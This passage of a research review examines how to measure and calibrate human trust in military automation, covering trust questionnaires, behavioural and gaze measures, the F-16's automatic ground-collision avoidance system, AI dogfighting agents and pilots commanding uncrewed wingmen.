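| Questionnaires | What people believe about the machine and are willing to say | Changes during the mission, and beliefs that don't affect behaviour |
| Behaviour | What people do with the machine, moment by moment | Their reasons, which may be workload or a lack of alternatives |
| Physiology and gaze | Arousal and attention, continuously | What caused them |

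### Questionnaires

The most widely used published questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "the system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers get a single score by reversing the ratings of the negative statements and combining them with the rest, which treats distrust as the absence of trust.

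Soldiers' answers don't always fit the assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) analysed checklists from seven soldiers who operated a crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. Ratings of the positive statements correlated with each other (0.52 on average), as did ratings of the negative ones (0.32), but there was almost no correlation between the two sets (−0.02). A gunner may find a system dependable and still be wary of it, and a single score would put him in the middle of the scale with someone who has no strong opinion.

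Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales also note that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words about trust into the checklist's statements, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the checklist skews answers towards trust, so a score above the midpoint may be weak evidence that a crew trusts the machine. Comparing scores from the same form under two conditions is safer, but the comparison fails if researchers reword the form between studies. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a questionnaire's validation.

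Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale asks people to estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet various criteria. A tester can check some of these estimates by counting how often the robot meets the criterion, which is impossible with a rating such as 5 out of 7 for integrity. The full scale has 40 items, so it suits the start and end of a mission. A 14-item version works better for software without a body.

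Propensity scales measure how readily a person trusts automation in general. They often have only six items, and people fill them in before they use the machine. Kohn and colleagues report that people's propensity to trust matters less as they gain experience with a particular machine, so these scales are more useful when a crew is new to the machine.

Questionnaires depend on memory if given after the mission and interrupt the work if given during it. Some researchers therefore ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues used a repeated one-question rating in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). If there is time for a second question, it should probably be about self-confidence. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that operators rely on automation when their trust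 in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, so a tired pilot with modest trust in an autopilot may still use it because she has even less confidence in her own flying.

Most of these questionnaires come from research on automation or on trust between people. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that they miss features specific to teams of people and machines. The US Army's Armaments Center has since created a survey for AI weapon systems. Its researchers collected trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in exercises and simulations, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

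### Behaviour

Behavioural measures don't depend on what people are willing to say, and a simulator can log them without interrupting anyone, but they are harder to interpret.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task unprompted | Trust | The task is tedious |
| Complying with a prompt | Trust | The crew is too busy to consider it |
| Intervening to take control back | Distrust | The machine has just made a mistake |
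| Checking a recommendation first | Distrust | Checking is cheap and the crew has little else to do |
| Accepting a recommendation quickly | Trust | The right answer is obvious |
| Responding slowly when the machine fails | Trust, perhaps too much | The crew was dealing with something else |

A fast response can indicate either trust or distrust, because a crew that trusts the machine should accept its advice quickly but may be slow to notice its failures. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response time as mixed. They advise researchers to check any behavioural measure against a validated questionnaire, but this check works only if the behaviour and the questionnaire answers are related.

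### The Army aviator experiment

Ranes and colleagues tested that relationship at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and published their report in November 2025. The participants were 17 Army aviators, all but one of them men, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average. They performed the same four simultaneous tasks as in the handover experiment: tracking, fuel, radio calls and fault monitoring.

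Aviators could delegate any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if performance on a task fell below a threshold. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70% reliability and two with 90%. They filled in a six-item propensity scale before the trials, rated their workload during them, and filled in the Jian checklist after each one.

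The two questionnaires agreed with each other. Each extra point of general trust went with about 1.4 more points on the checklist (p = .047). But neither predicted how long aviators left the automation on (all p > .48). Nor did they predict delegation or compliance, where the smallest p-value was .386. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for one below .05.)

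The kind of task predicted whether aviators delegated it. Out of 68 trials, they delegated fuel management in 59 and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and fault monitoring in 24. Fuel management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them frees more of the aviator's attention. Higher workload predicted that aviators would follow a prompt. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

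Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher (p < .001), but not with lower reported workload (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators kept monitoring the automation, so the job felt no easier. The aviators chose when to use the automation, so the score difference may partly reflect the moments and tasks they chose.

How long automation stayed on was also more strongly linked to delegation than to compliance. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that control over the decision matters. Timing could also explain it. A prompt appears only after performance has dropped, so automation that starts with a prompt has less of the trial left to run.

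Aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability (all p > .10). This may reflect poor resolution, but it could also be sensible, because both versions are worth using if an aviator doing four tasks at once would manage only 60% on one of them. The trials were also short. If the machine handled, say, ten separate events in a trial, the 70% version would make no more mistakes than the 90% version about one time in five, and an aviator who saw both might not know which was better.

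With one trust propensity score for each of 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and reliance. The aviators also faced no consequences for a wrong decision, and trust might predict reliance better when a mistake could lose the aircraft. Even so, a checklist score cannot replace a usage log in this kind of task.

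*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024), a wider review, also favoured behavioural measures. Scientists rated the quality of the research, and military pilots rated how well each measure would suit their work. The review recommended 28 measures, advised caution with 23 and rejected 6. An earlier report on measures for these settings rated behavioural measures highest and noted that the suitable physiological measures track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

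### Heart rate and brain signals

Crowell and colleagues found that soldiers' trust in their machines was associated with a faster heart rate (r = 0.37) and less variation between beats (r = −0.30). This is the opposite of the pattern expected under the usual theory, which is that a trusted partner makes work less stressful and so slows the heart and increases the variation. Trust in human teammates was associated with more variation (r = 0.22), as expected. A monitor designed to treat calm as a sign of trust would therefore have given misleading results about these soldiers' trust in their machines.

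The reversal may not occur in other crews. The analysis seems to have treated dozens of ratings from the same seven people as independent, so one or two unusual soldiers could have produced much of the pattern. Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart-rate variability or sweat as the main measure of trust.

Brain signals are, in principle, a more direct measure of trust. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a response to unexpected machine behaviour within a fraction of a second, without anyone having to question the crew. But a good manoeuvre can also surprise a pilot, so the response does not necessarily indicate distrust. Kohn and colleagues consider these methods suited mainly to research on how trust works and would avoid them in routine trials.

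### Where the pilot looks

Eye tracking is the most common physiological measure and the one Kohn and colleagues recommend most strongly. Researchers usually measure how often and how long a person looks at the part of the display that shows the machine's work, and treat less looking as a sign of more trust. Many of the supporting studies involve automated cars, where a driver who trusts the car can look away from the road. Results from more complex patterns of eye movement have been inconsistent.

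Eye tracking works best when the machine has its own area of the screen and the operator has no other reason to look there. Highland and colleagues used it in live dogfights, where a pilot may look outside either to check the agent or to find the enemy. Less looking could also be a sign of complacency, as in the handover experiment.

In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried to infer trust automatically from gaze. They used data from 22 people, some with military or drone experience, who directed four or eight simulated drones searching for tornado survivors. The system's route suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes. The researchers divided each person's trust ratings into high and low, then mapped where that person had looked in the 30 seconds before each rating.

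Gaze was more scattered before low trust ratings and more concentrated before high ones. Gibbs and colleagues had predicted that people who trusted the system would look longer at its important parts because they were using the information there, not seeking reassurance. This is nearly the reverse of the rule from the car studies. People can look at a machine's output to check it or to use it, and the right interpretation depends on the display.

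Their best model classified 76% of the ratings correctly, but their other figures weaken their claim that gaze is reliable for identifying trust. The model caught every low rating (a recall of 1.00), and only 76% of the ratings it called low were low (a precision of 0.76). A rule that always answered "low trust" would get the same scores if 76% of the ratings were low. The model also needed earlier data from each person, and a version meant to work on new people performed poorly. Gaze patterns may well contain information about trust, but these results do not show that the classifier could extract it.

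### Trust in a whole crew

In a larger crew, one soldier may trust the robot while another warns everybody about it. The US Army Research Laboratory has therefore tried to measure trust across the team, using speech and messages as well as individual ratings. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software for doing this. The software offers about 40 questionnaires, shows who is talking on each radio network and counts words in categories such as swearing or anger.

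The software also draws the crew as a network, with a line between any two people who communicate. One statistic, betweenness centrality, measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If the drivers hear about a robot's sensors only through the gunner, he has high betweenness, and his opinion of the robot may shape what they know. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that efforts to repair trust start with such people, though the statistic doesn't measure whether anyone trusts the robot.

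The first version coloured high trust green and low trust red, so a commander would see green for a crew that completely trusted a failing robot. Neubauer and colleagues recognise this problem and say that green may later need to mean calibrated trust. The software would then need data on the robot's performance, which they plan to add. They also acknowledge that nobody has fully validated the communication and physiological measures.

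Crowell and colleagues looked for measures of trust in two weeks of simulated armoured missions. When soldiers trusted the automation more, they used fewer adjectives (r = −0.22), perhaps because they relied on the shared display to describe what they saw. They talked more when they trusted each other more (r = 0.20). Pupil sizes were more closely correlated in pairs who operated the same vehicle (0.25 on average) than in other pairs (0.14). None of the trust questionnaires tested was related to how quickly crews hit targets.

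They examined about 300 variables, so around 15 would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. One analysis corrected for this across 287 physiological measures. After the correction, none was related to trust in teammates, but a few were related to trust in the machines. One of these was variation in pupil size, which Crowell and colleagues suggest may reflect boredom. These are leads to follow up in bigger crews. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Army researchers Brewer, Baker and colleagues also applied team measures to crews in the field, during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson in 2020.

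### A plan for one trial

Suppose testers want to know whether air-defence crews trust a classifier appropriately. They could proceed like this:

1. Run the classifier alone on the tracks for each condition and count how often it is right.
2. Vary its reliability widely, from excellent to poor, and give different crews the conditions in different orders. Make each condition long enough for the crew to see several mistakes.
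3. Pause during each condition and ask the crew how many of the next 100 labels will be right, and how many they would get right by themselves.
4. Log every label and whether the crew accepted or overrode it. Afterwards, mark each override as right or wrong, and count the mistakes that the crew accepted.
5. Record workload and gaze to help explain the overrides.
6. Report the results for each condition separately.

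The last step matters because averages can hide important differences. In this invented example, two crews each see 100 labels in every condition, and a crew that overrides a wrong label always gets the right answer.

| Condition | Labels that are right | Crew A expects | Crew B expects | Crew A's overrides (right) | Crew B's overrides (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 90 | 75 | 2 (1) | 15 (2) |
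| Light jamming | 85 | 85 | 80 | 8 (5) | 15 (5) |
| Heavy jamming | 70 | 70 | 70 | 18 (13) | 15 (7) |
| Decoys | 50 | 55 | 75 | 32 (26) | 15 (10) |
| Average or total | 75 | 75 | 75 | 60 (45) | 60 (24) |

Both crews expect 75 labels in 100 to be right, which matches the classifier's average accuracy, and both override it 60 times. But in individual conditions, Crew A's expectations are off by an average of 2.5 points and Crew B's by 12.5. Crew B trusts the classifier too little in clear conditions and far too much when there are decoys.

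The classifier alone gets 300 of the 400 tracks right. Crew A corrects 45 mistakes and introduces 15, which raises the total to 330. Crew B corrects 24 and introduces 36, which lowers the total to 288, 12 fewer than the classifier gets alone.

Testers should not draw strong conclusions from a small gap between a crew's guess and the classifier's score. With 100 labels, a classifier that gets 50 right could have a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%. Crew A's guess of 55 in the decoy condition is within that range, and Crew B's guess of 75 is well outside it.

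## Pilots and the automation that flies their own aircraft

Since 2014, US Air Force pilots have flown F-16s that can briefly take control to avoid hitting the ground. More recently, a few pilots have sat in jets while software flew an entire dogfight. Researchers have studied pilots' trust in both kinds of automation, and these are among the few trust studies of people whose lives depend directly on the machine.

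### How the ground-collision system works

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed collision-avoidance work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had carried six warning systems. They often went off too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to them. The accident rate per flight hour did not change.

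The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies the escape itself. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe the steps:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
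4. It compares the projected path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

A jet in a diving attack is always heading for the ground, so its direction of flight alone is a poor indicator of danger. The software therefore also models the escape manoeuvre and calculates how long the pilot can wait before that manoeuvre would no longer clear the terrain.

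### Why it waits

To find out how late a pull-up should start, engineers ran flight tests in 1997 with Swedish support. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that one rule approximately fitted the results for all aircraft: pilots will accept an automatic pull-up if it starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard recovery would clear the ground.

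Earlier designers had set their limits in feet above the ground. The table shows why a limit in seconds works better. It assumes flat ground, a steady 450 knots, level wings and an immediate 5 g pull.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Descent in 1.5 seconds | Greatest height at which pilots would accept a pull-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 70 ft | 200 ft | 270 ft |
| 30° | 590 ft | 570 ft | 1,160 ft |
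| 60° | 2,110 ft | 990 ft | 3,100 ft |

A warning set at 3,100 feet would sound throughout a low-level flight, and one set at 270 feet would come too late in either of the steeper dives.

The 1.5 seconds also has to cover the system's own errors. The map, the navigation and the model of the escape are all slightly inaccurate, so the software adds a safety margin by starting the pull-up early. If complete protection needed a margin of two seconds, the designers would have to choose between annoying pilots and accepting some crashes.

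Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design rules for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance above recovering the aircraft.

That order suits a safety device that pilots can switch off. Suppose a more cautious version would prevent every ground collision but annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off on one flight in ten. If crashes were equally likely on every flight, it would prevent 90% of them. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, so their version would do better if pilots always left it on. The cautious version would prevent more crashes only if pilots switched it off on fewer than 2%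 of flights. An unnecessary pull-up can also ruin an attack or expose a low-flying jet to enemy radar.

Pilots also wanted final authority over the aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the system at any time. According to the NASA engineer Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds during a pull-up. The team concluded that total override would reduce protection. The system in service does have an override, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. An override should at least require a deliberate action, because a disoriented pilot may push the stick the wrong way while feeling sure it is the right way.

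### What pilots thought of it

Before the system entered service, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown it. They found that the pilots trusted it mainly because it did not give false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its escape manoeuvre matched their own training.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that pilots also trusted the system more because they respected its engineers, and that they preferred to hear about new technology from another pilot rather than a manager. False rumours reduced their trust. One was that the system had failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not carry it.

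Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph like Lee and See's, where a diagonal line represents perfect calibration. The 11 who did so generally started with too little trust and ended just below the line. But the pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows only that their trust came close to matching their opinion of the system, which could have been wrong.

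The interviews also contained early signs of misuse and disuse. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. Others thought their colleagues needed it but they themselves did not. Some officials who controlled funding also believed that good pilots don't crash, so the programme's supporters promoted the system as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

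Test pilots disagreed most about the display. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, and they meet when the pull-up begins. They warn the pilot and give her a chance to recover first, but she could also use them to judge how low she can go. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues propose comparing how low pilots fly in a simulator with and without the chevrons. That would be more informative than asking pilots whether the display makes them bolder.

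Researchers then studied the system in ordinary squadrons. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* lists bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea among the field study's sites. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews from the study's first year. Reliable performance, including lives saved, shaped pilots' trust. Pilots attributed the system's faults to hardware problems, which may have protected their trust in the software. They also said that activations did not damage reputations, which is encouraging because some people in the profession think a good pilot should never need one. Like the test pilots, they suggested that the chevrons could change how people fly.

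Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. That is plausible, but interviews can't show whether pilots who say they fly as before actually do. Flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced could show whether pilots now fly lower or pull up later.

In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The others had to decide how far to trust the system based on training, its record and their colleagues' stories. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how much they used it. Most pilots could not have learned how useful it was from their own flights, so a confirmed save elsewhere in the fleet could greatly affect their opinion of it.

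### Aircraft and pilots saved

The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system. An undated Lockheed Martin page gives the same totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gave an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020.

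Lockheed Martin describes one save in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed turn in training. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up. He then woke and pulled harder. A story like this can persuade a pilot who has never experienced an activation, especially one who thinks only careless pilots need help.

A count of saves is less useful for measuring safety than the number of ground collisions per flight hour, compared between similar F-16s with and without Auto-GCAS. The count doesn't show how many hours the equipped aircraft flew, how many crashes the system failed to prevent, or whether a pilot might have recovered unaided. Collisions per flight hour was also the measure that revealed the failure of the six warning systems. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has said that Auto-GCAS "essentially solved" ground collisions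 in the F-16 versions that carried it, and comparing the collision rates would show whether he is right.

The laboratory has also developed a combined system that prevents mid-air collisions. Fighters often pass close to each other on purpose in training, so this system must also wait until the last instant to act, to avoid interfering. The laboratory says the system performed well in flight tests in 2017 but still needed a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft before it could enter service.

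### Trust in software that dogfights

In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution, the programme that produced the dogfighting agents. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, DARPA said the programme would "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust in combat autonomy performance", though calibrating trust can also mean lowering it.

Highland and colleagues ran a live-flight experiment with nine pilots from the Air Force's Test Pilot School. They compared the pilots' cross-checks, workload and disengagements of the agent with conventional trust ratings, and concluded that these signals could indicate trust in real time. The cockpit could then respond to changes in trust during the fight.

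To distinguish calibrated trust from overtrust, the cockpit would also need a running estimate of the agent's ability, perhaps based on its record in similar situations. Checking the agent every ten seconds may be enough at 20,000 feet but far too little at 2,000. Nine test pilots are also a small and unusual sample. Koltai and colleagues found that test pilots are trained to be sceptical of new systems, so squadron pilots might check the agent less.

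A pilot can take on a second task during combat only if she has enough attention to spare. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how a pilot's workload changes during combat manoeuvres while software has control. The possible causes of these changes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information in the cockpit. Knowing which of these affect workload would help designers decide when to give the pilot another task and when to let her watch.

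Smith and Schnell tested an attention-calibration system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Participants experienced real combat manoeuvres in flight, but the experimenters only simulated autonomous agents' control of the aircraft. Participants worked on other combat tasks with and without the system. With it, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

An example shows what such a system has to achieve. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that will become unrecoverable in six seconds, and the pilot needs 2.5 seconds to understand the problem and take over. She must therefore look at the agent's flying within 3.5 seconds of the mistake. If she alternates between watching it for one second and working on her sensors for five, she will look too late for a quarter of mistakes that happen at random moments. If she never looks away for more than 3.5 seconds, she can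 catch all of them, provided one glance reveals the problem.

When the jet is far from both the ground and the enemy, the pilot might have 20 seconds to spare and could safely look away for much longer than she could near either one. Reminders at fixed intervals would therefore come too often when the jet is safe and too rarely when it is in danger. To work well, the aid needs to account for where she is looking and how quickly a mistake could become fatal.

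Pilots' trust rose in Smith and Schnell's experiment, but this may not have been an improvement. They may have been trusting the attention system to tell them when to look, as some German fighter pilots did with gaze-based alerts. A stronger test would introduce agent errors without warning, including some that the attention system misses, and count how many the pilots catch in time.

### Safety pilots in the X-62A

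The X-62A is the modified F-16 that DARPA's AI agents flew in 2022. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an AI agent flew it against a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat. Kendall was willing to rely on the agent and the people supervising the flight, but his ride doesn't show whether an ordinary pilot would notice and correct a mistake by the agent.

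A safety pilot's main job is to watch the agent and take over if it does something dangerous. A pilot in combat would have to do this while managing a battle. A safety pilot may notice an error after one second and a busy pilot only after five, so test flights could make the arrangement look safer than it would be in combat.

Even if an agent completes 30 engagements without a takeover, the true share of engagements that need one could still be almost 10%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Test teams should also record near-takeovers, such as when the safety pilot reaches for the stick and then waits. Two pilots watching the same manoeuvre may disagree about whether it has become dangerous, so the number of takeovers depends on the pilot as well as the agent.

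A safety pilot also needs a simple action that works before the pilot has diagnosed the fault, such as Search's pre-planned heading for the YFQ-42A. Auto-GCAS follows the same principle, since rolling level and pulling up is usually right whatever caused the dive. A dogfight may have no equally simple escape, because levelling the wings could keep the jet from hitting the ground but make it an easy target for the aircraft behind it.

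### Brief takeovers and continuous control

| | Ground-collision system | Dogfighting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Brief moments on very few flights | The whole fight |
| The pilot's job | Leave it on and fly as before | Watch it while doing other work |
| Evidence of success | A jet that was about to crash flies away | A good result, which may owe something to luck or a weak opponent |
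| Time to correct a mistake | Almost none | Often a few seconds |
| Sign of overtrust | Flying lower or more aggressively | Looking away for too long |

The pilot's main decision about the ground-collision system is whether to leave it on. Engineers had years to reduce false alarms before she had to make that decision, and the system does only one thing, so evidence from one save applies fairly directly to the next emergency. With the dogfighting agent, she has to decide every few seconds whether to keep watching, look away or take over. A win in one fight is much weaker evidence of how the agent will perform in the next, where the opponent may behave differently.

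A few years without trouble could justify leaving Auto-GCAS on, but would not justify a pilot paying less attention to an agent in an unfamiliar fight. An agent also needs tests against many kinds of opponent.

Designers could combine the two by letting the ground-collision system interrupt an agent that flies too low. This would protect against one of the agent's worst mistakes even if the pilot were looking elsewhere. But the pilot might then watch the agent less, much as some test pilots said the system would change how they flew. The ground-collision system would not protect her from a second enemy aircraft, or from a missile if the agent climbed into its path.

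## Pilots commanding autonomous wingmen

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that carries out orders from a pilot in a crewed one. The US Air Force calls its version a collaborative combat aircraft. The pilot commanding a wingman has less information and less direct control than a pilot who sits in a jet while software flies it. She can't feel the wingman turn and may not be able to see it, so she relies on its reports over a radio link. She also can't take over its controls, so she can correct it only by sending another order.

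### Orders, reports and corrections

In the Air & Space Forces Association panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Colonel Tim Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, described two kinds of software in autonomous wingmen. Flight autonomy handles takeoff, follows waypoints and keeps the aircraft from crashing, while mission autonomy carries out tactics. A Predator drone has a person at the controls all the time, and a Global Hawk follows a route that people set, but a wingman gets a tactical task and works out how to do it. Helfrich compared the pilot to a coach calling plays.

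The table gives some examples of orders and what each leaves to the pilot.

| Order | What the software works out | What the pilot has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Search this area" | The search pattern and where to point the sensors | Whether it covered the whole area, and whether its contacts are real |
| "Patrol here" | When to turn and how close to fly to the boundary | Whether an odd turn is a better route or a fault |
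| "Attack this target" | The approach and the timing | Whether it has the right target and a clear line of fire |
| "Hold fire" | How to stay safe and keep the target in range | Whether it received the order, and when to lift it |

The wingman should hold fire by default, as in the plan for the strike on the air defences, because someone may die if the link drops a "hold fire" order. Losing a "search" order only wastes some of the team's time. Helfrich's red line is that a human must make the decision to use lethal force.

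Deciding when to correct the wingman is harder. Suppose it is searching a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an autonomous agent might cut across to cover more ground, and its commander would see only an unexpected turn. If the turn points the wingman at another aircraft, the ground or a boundary, she should correct it immediately, because an unnecessary correction wastes a little search time while a late one could cause a collision. Otherwise, she can wait and see whether the new route still covers the area.

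Search proposes using simulators to map how reliably an agent does each task, and sorting tasks by how hard they are for the agent, so that operators don't have to rely on intuition alone. A change that a human would hardly notice, such as a patrol area that is no longer rectangular, may be a large one for software trained on rectangles.

### What the test flights show

Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* reports that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones in a training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in 2025. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Army Recognition reports that when an F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again in early 2026, the drone's tasks included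 a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's new wingmen, for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the pilot gave high-level tactical orders, while the wingman's software flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. A month later, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that software had flown several of these aircraft in formation and used long-range air combat tactics.

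These flights show that a pilot can send orders from a fighter and that the software can carry them out, but they provide much less evidence about trust. The October flight had only one wingman, so it can't show how a pilot would divide her attention among four. Hodges writes that the Eglin flight reduced pilots' workload but gives no measurements. Helfrich says that the F-22 trial built trust because the drone did in the air what it had done in simulation. That is a good reason to trust the drone in similar conditions, but the trial, like Kendall's ride in the X-62A, didn't test whether the pilot would notice a mistake.

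The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise with the YFQ-44A in which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every flight. The airmen's reactions, if recorded, should be a better guide to how squadrons will behave than those of engineers or test pilots.

A drone wingman may deserve more trust than a human one in some tasks, such as holding a precise position for an hour, and less in others. Equal trust is therefore the wrong goal, although a Navy tactics instructor quoted in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* thinks that pilots need to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones.

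### How distrust turns into micromanagement

According to Scielzo and Lin's *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025), when a wingman falls short of a pilot's expectations, she may stop trusting it, face a higher workload, and start to micromanage it, and the team may perform worse.

Checking on wingmen can quickly use up a pilot's time. Suppose she has four wingmen and each check takes five seconds. If she checks each one every two minutes, she spends 20 seconds of every 120 on checks, or a sixth of her time. If distrust makes her check each one every 30 seconds, she spends two-thirds of her time on it. With eight wingmen, a round of checks would take 40 seconds, so she could not check each one every 30 seconds even if she did nothing else.

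The pilot may also send the wingman one heading at a time instead of ordering it to "search this area". She then has to plan the search herself and gets little benefit from the wingman's software.

Takeovers like this are easy to count, and *Teammates Instead of Tools* treats each photograph an operator takes by hand as a sign of distrust in the drones. Frequent checking is weaker evidence of distrust. In the tornado-rescue simulation by Hartzler and colleagues, people read 81% of the sets of route suggestions before responding and accepted only 23 of 841 unread. Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so often because they had time.

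In the same experiment, operators found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. The search area also nearly doubled, so the number of drones may not be the only cause. With four drones, operators gave each one about 8.6 commands or other inputs in 12 minutes, or one input every 21 seconds across all four. With eight, each drone got only about 5.4, but operators still had to act every 17 seconds. Reported trust didn't change with the number of drones.

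Search says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for one order every five minutes. She can command a wingman only if she is willing to leave it alone that long, so distrust reduces the number she can use.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the aircraft and their sensors are connected (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate. The Air Force plans to have at least 500 wingmen by 2032, but the number each pilot will command is unclear. Past proposals range from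 three to eight.

Cropsey's claim was a judgement rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it. A simpler display will help only if the pilot is content with it, because a pilot who doubts a wingman will want the details that the designers removed.

Helfrich saw that when pilots first tried the cockpit tablet in simulation, they asked for more and more information because they wanted to pilot the wingman themselves. As they got used to the tablet, they asked for less, and they now tell newcomers that they won't need all that information. Inserting faults, as in the test suggested for the attention aid, would show whether the pilots' trust is well-founded or complacent.

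### Advice that starts well or badly

Scielzo and Lin used a realistic F-16 simulator to study 28 people's trust in wingmen. Half were military pilots with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and the rest had almost no flying experience. Each participant used a tablet in the cockpit to command four simulated wingmen on missions to attack enemy air defences.

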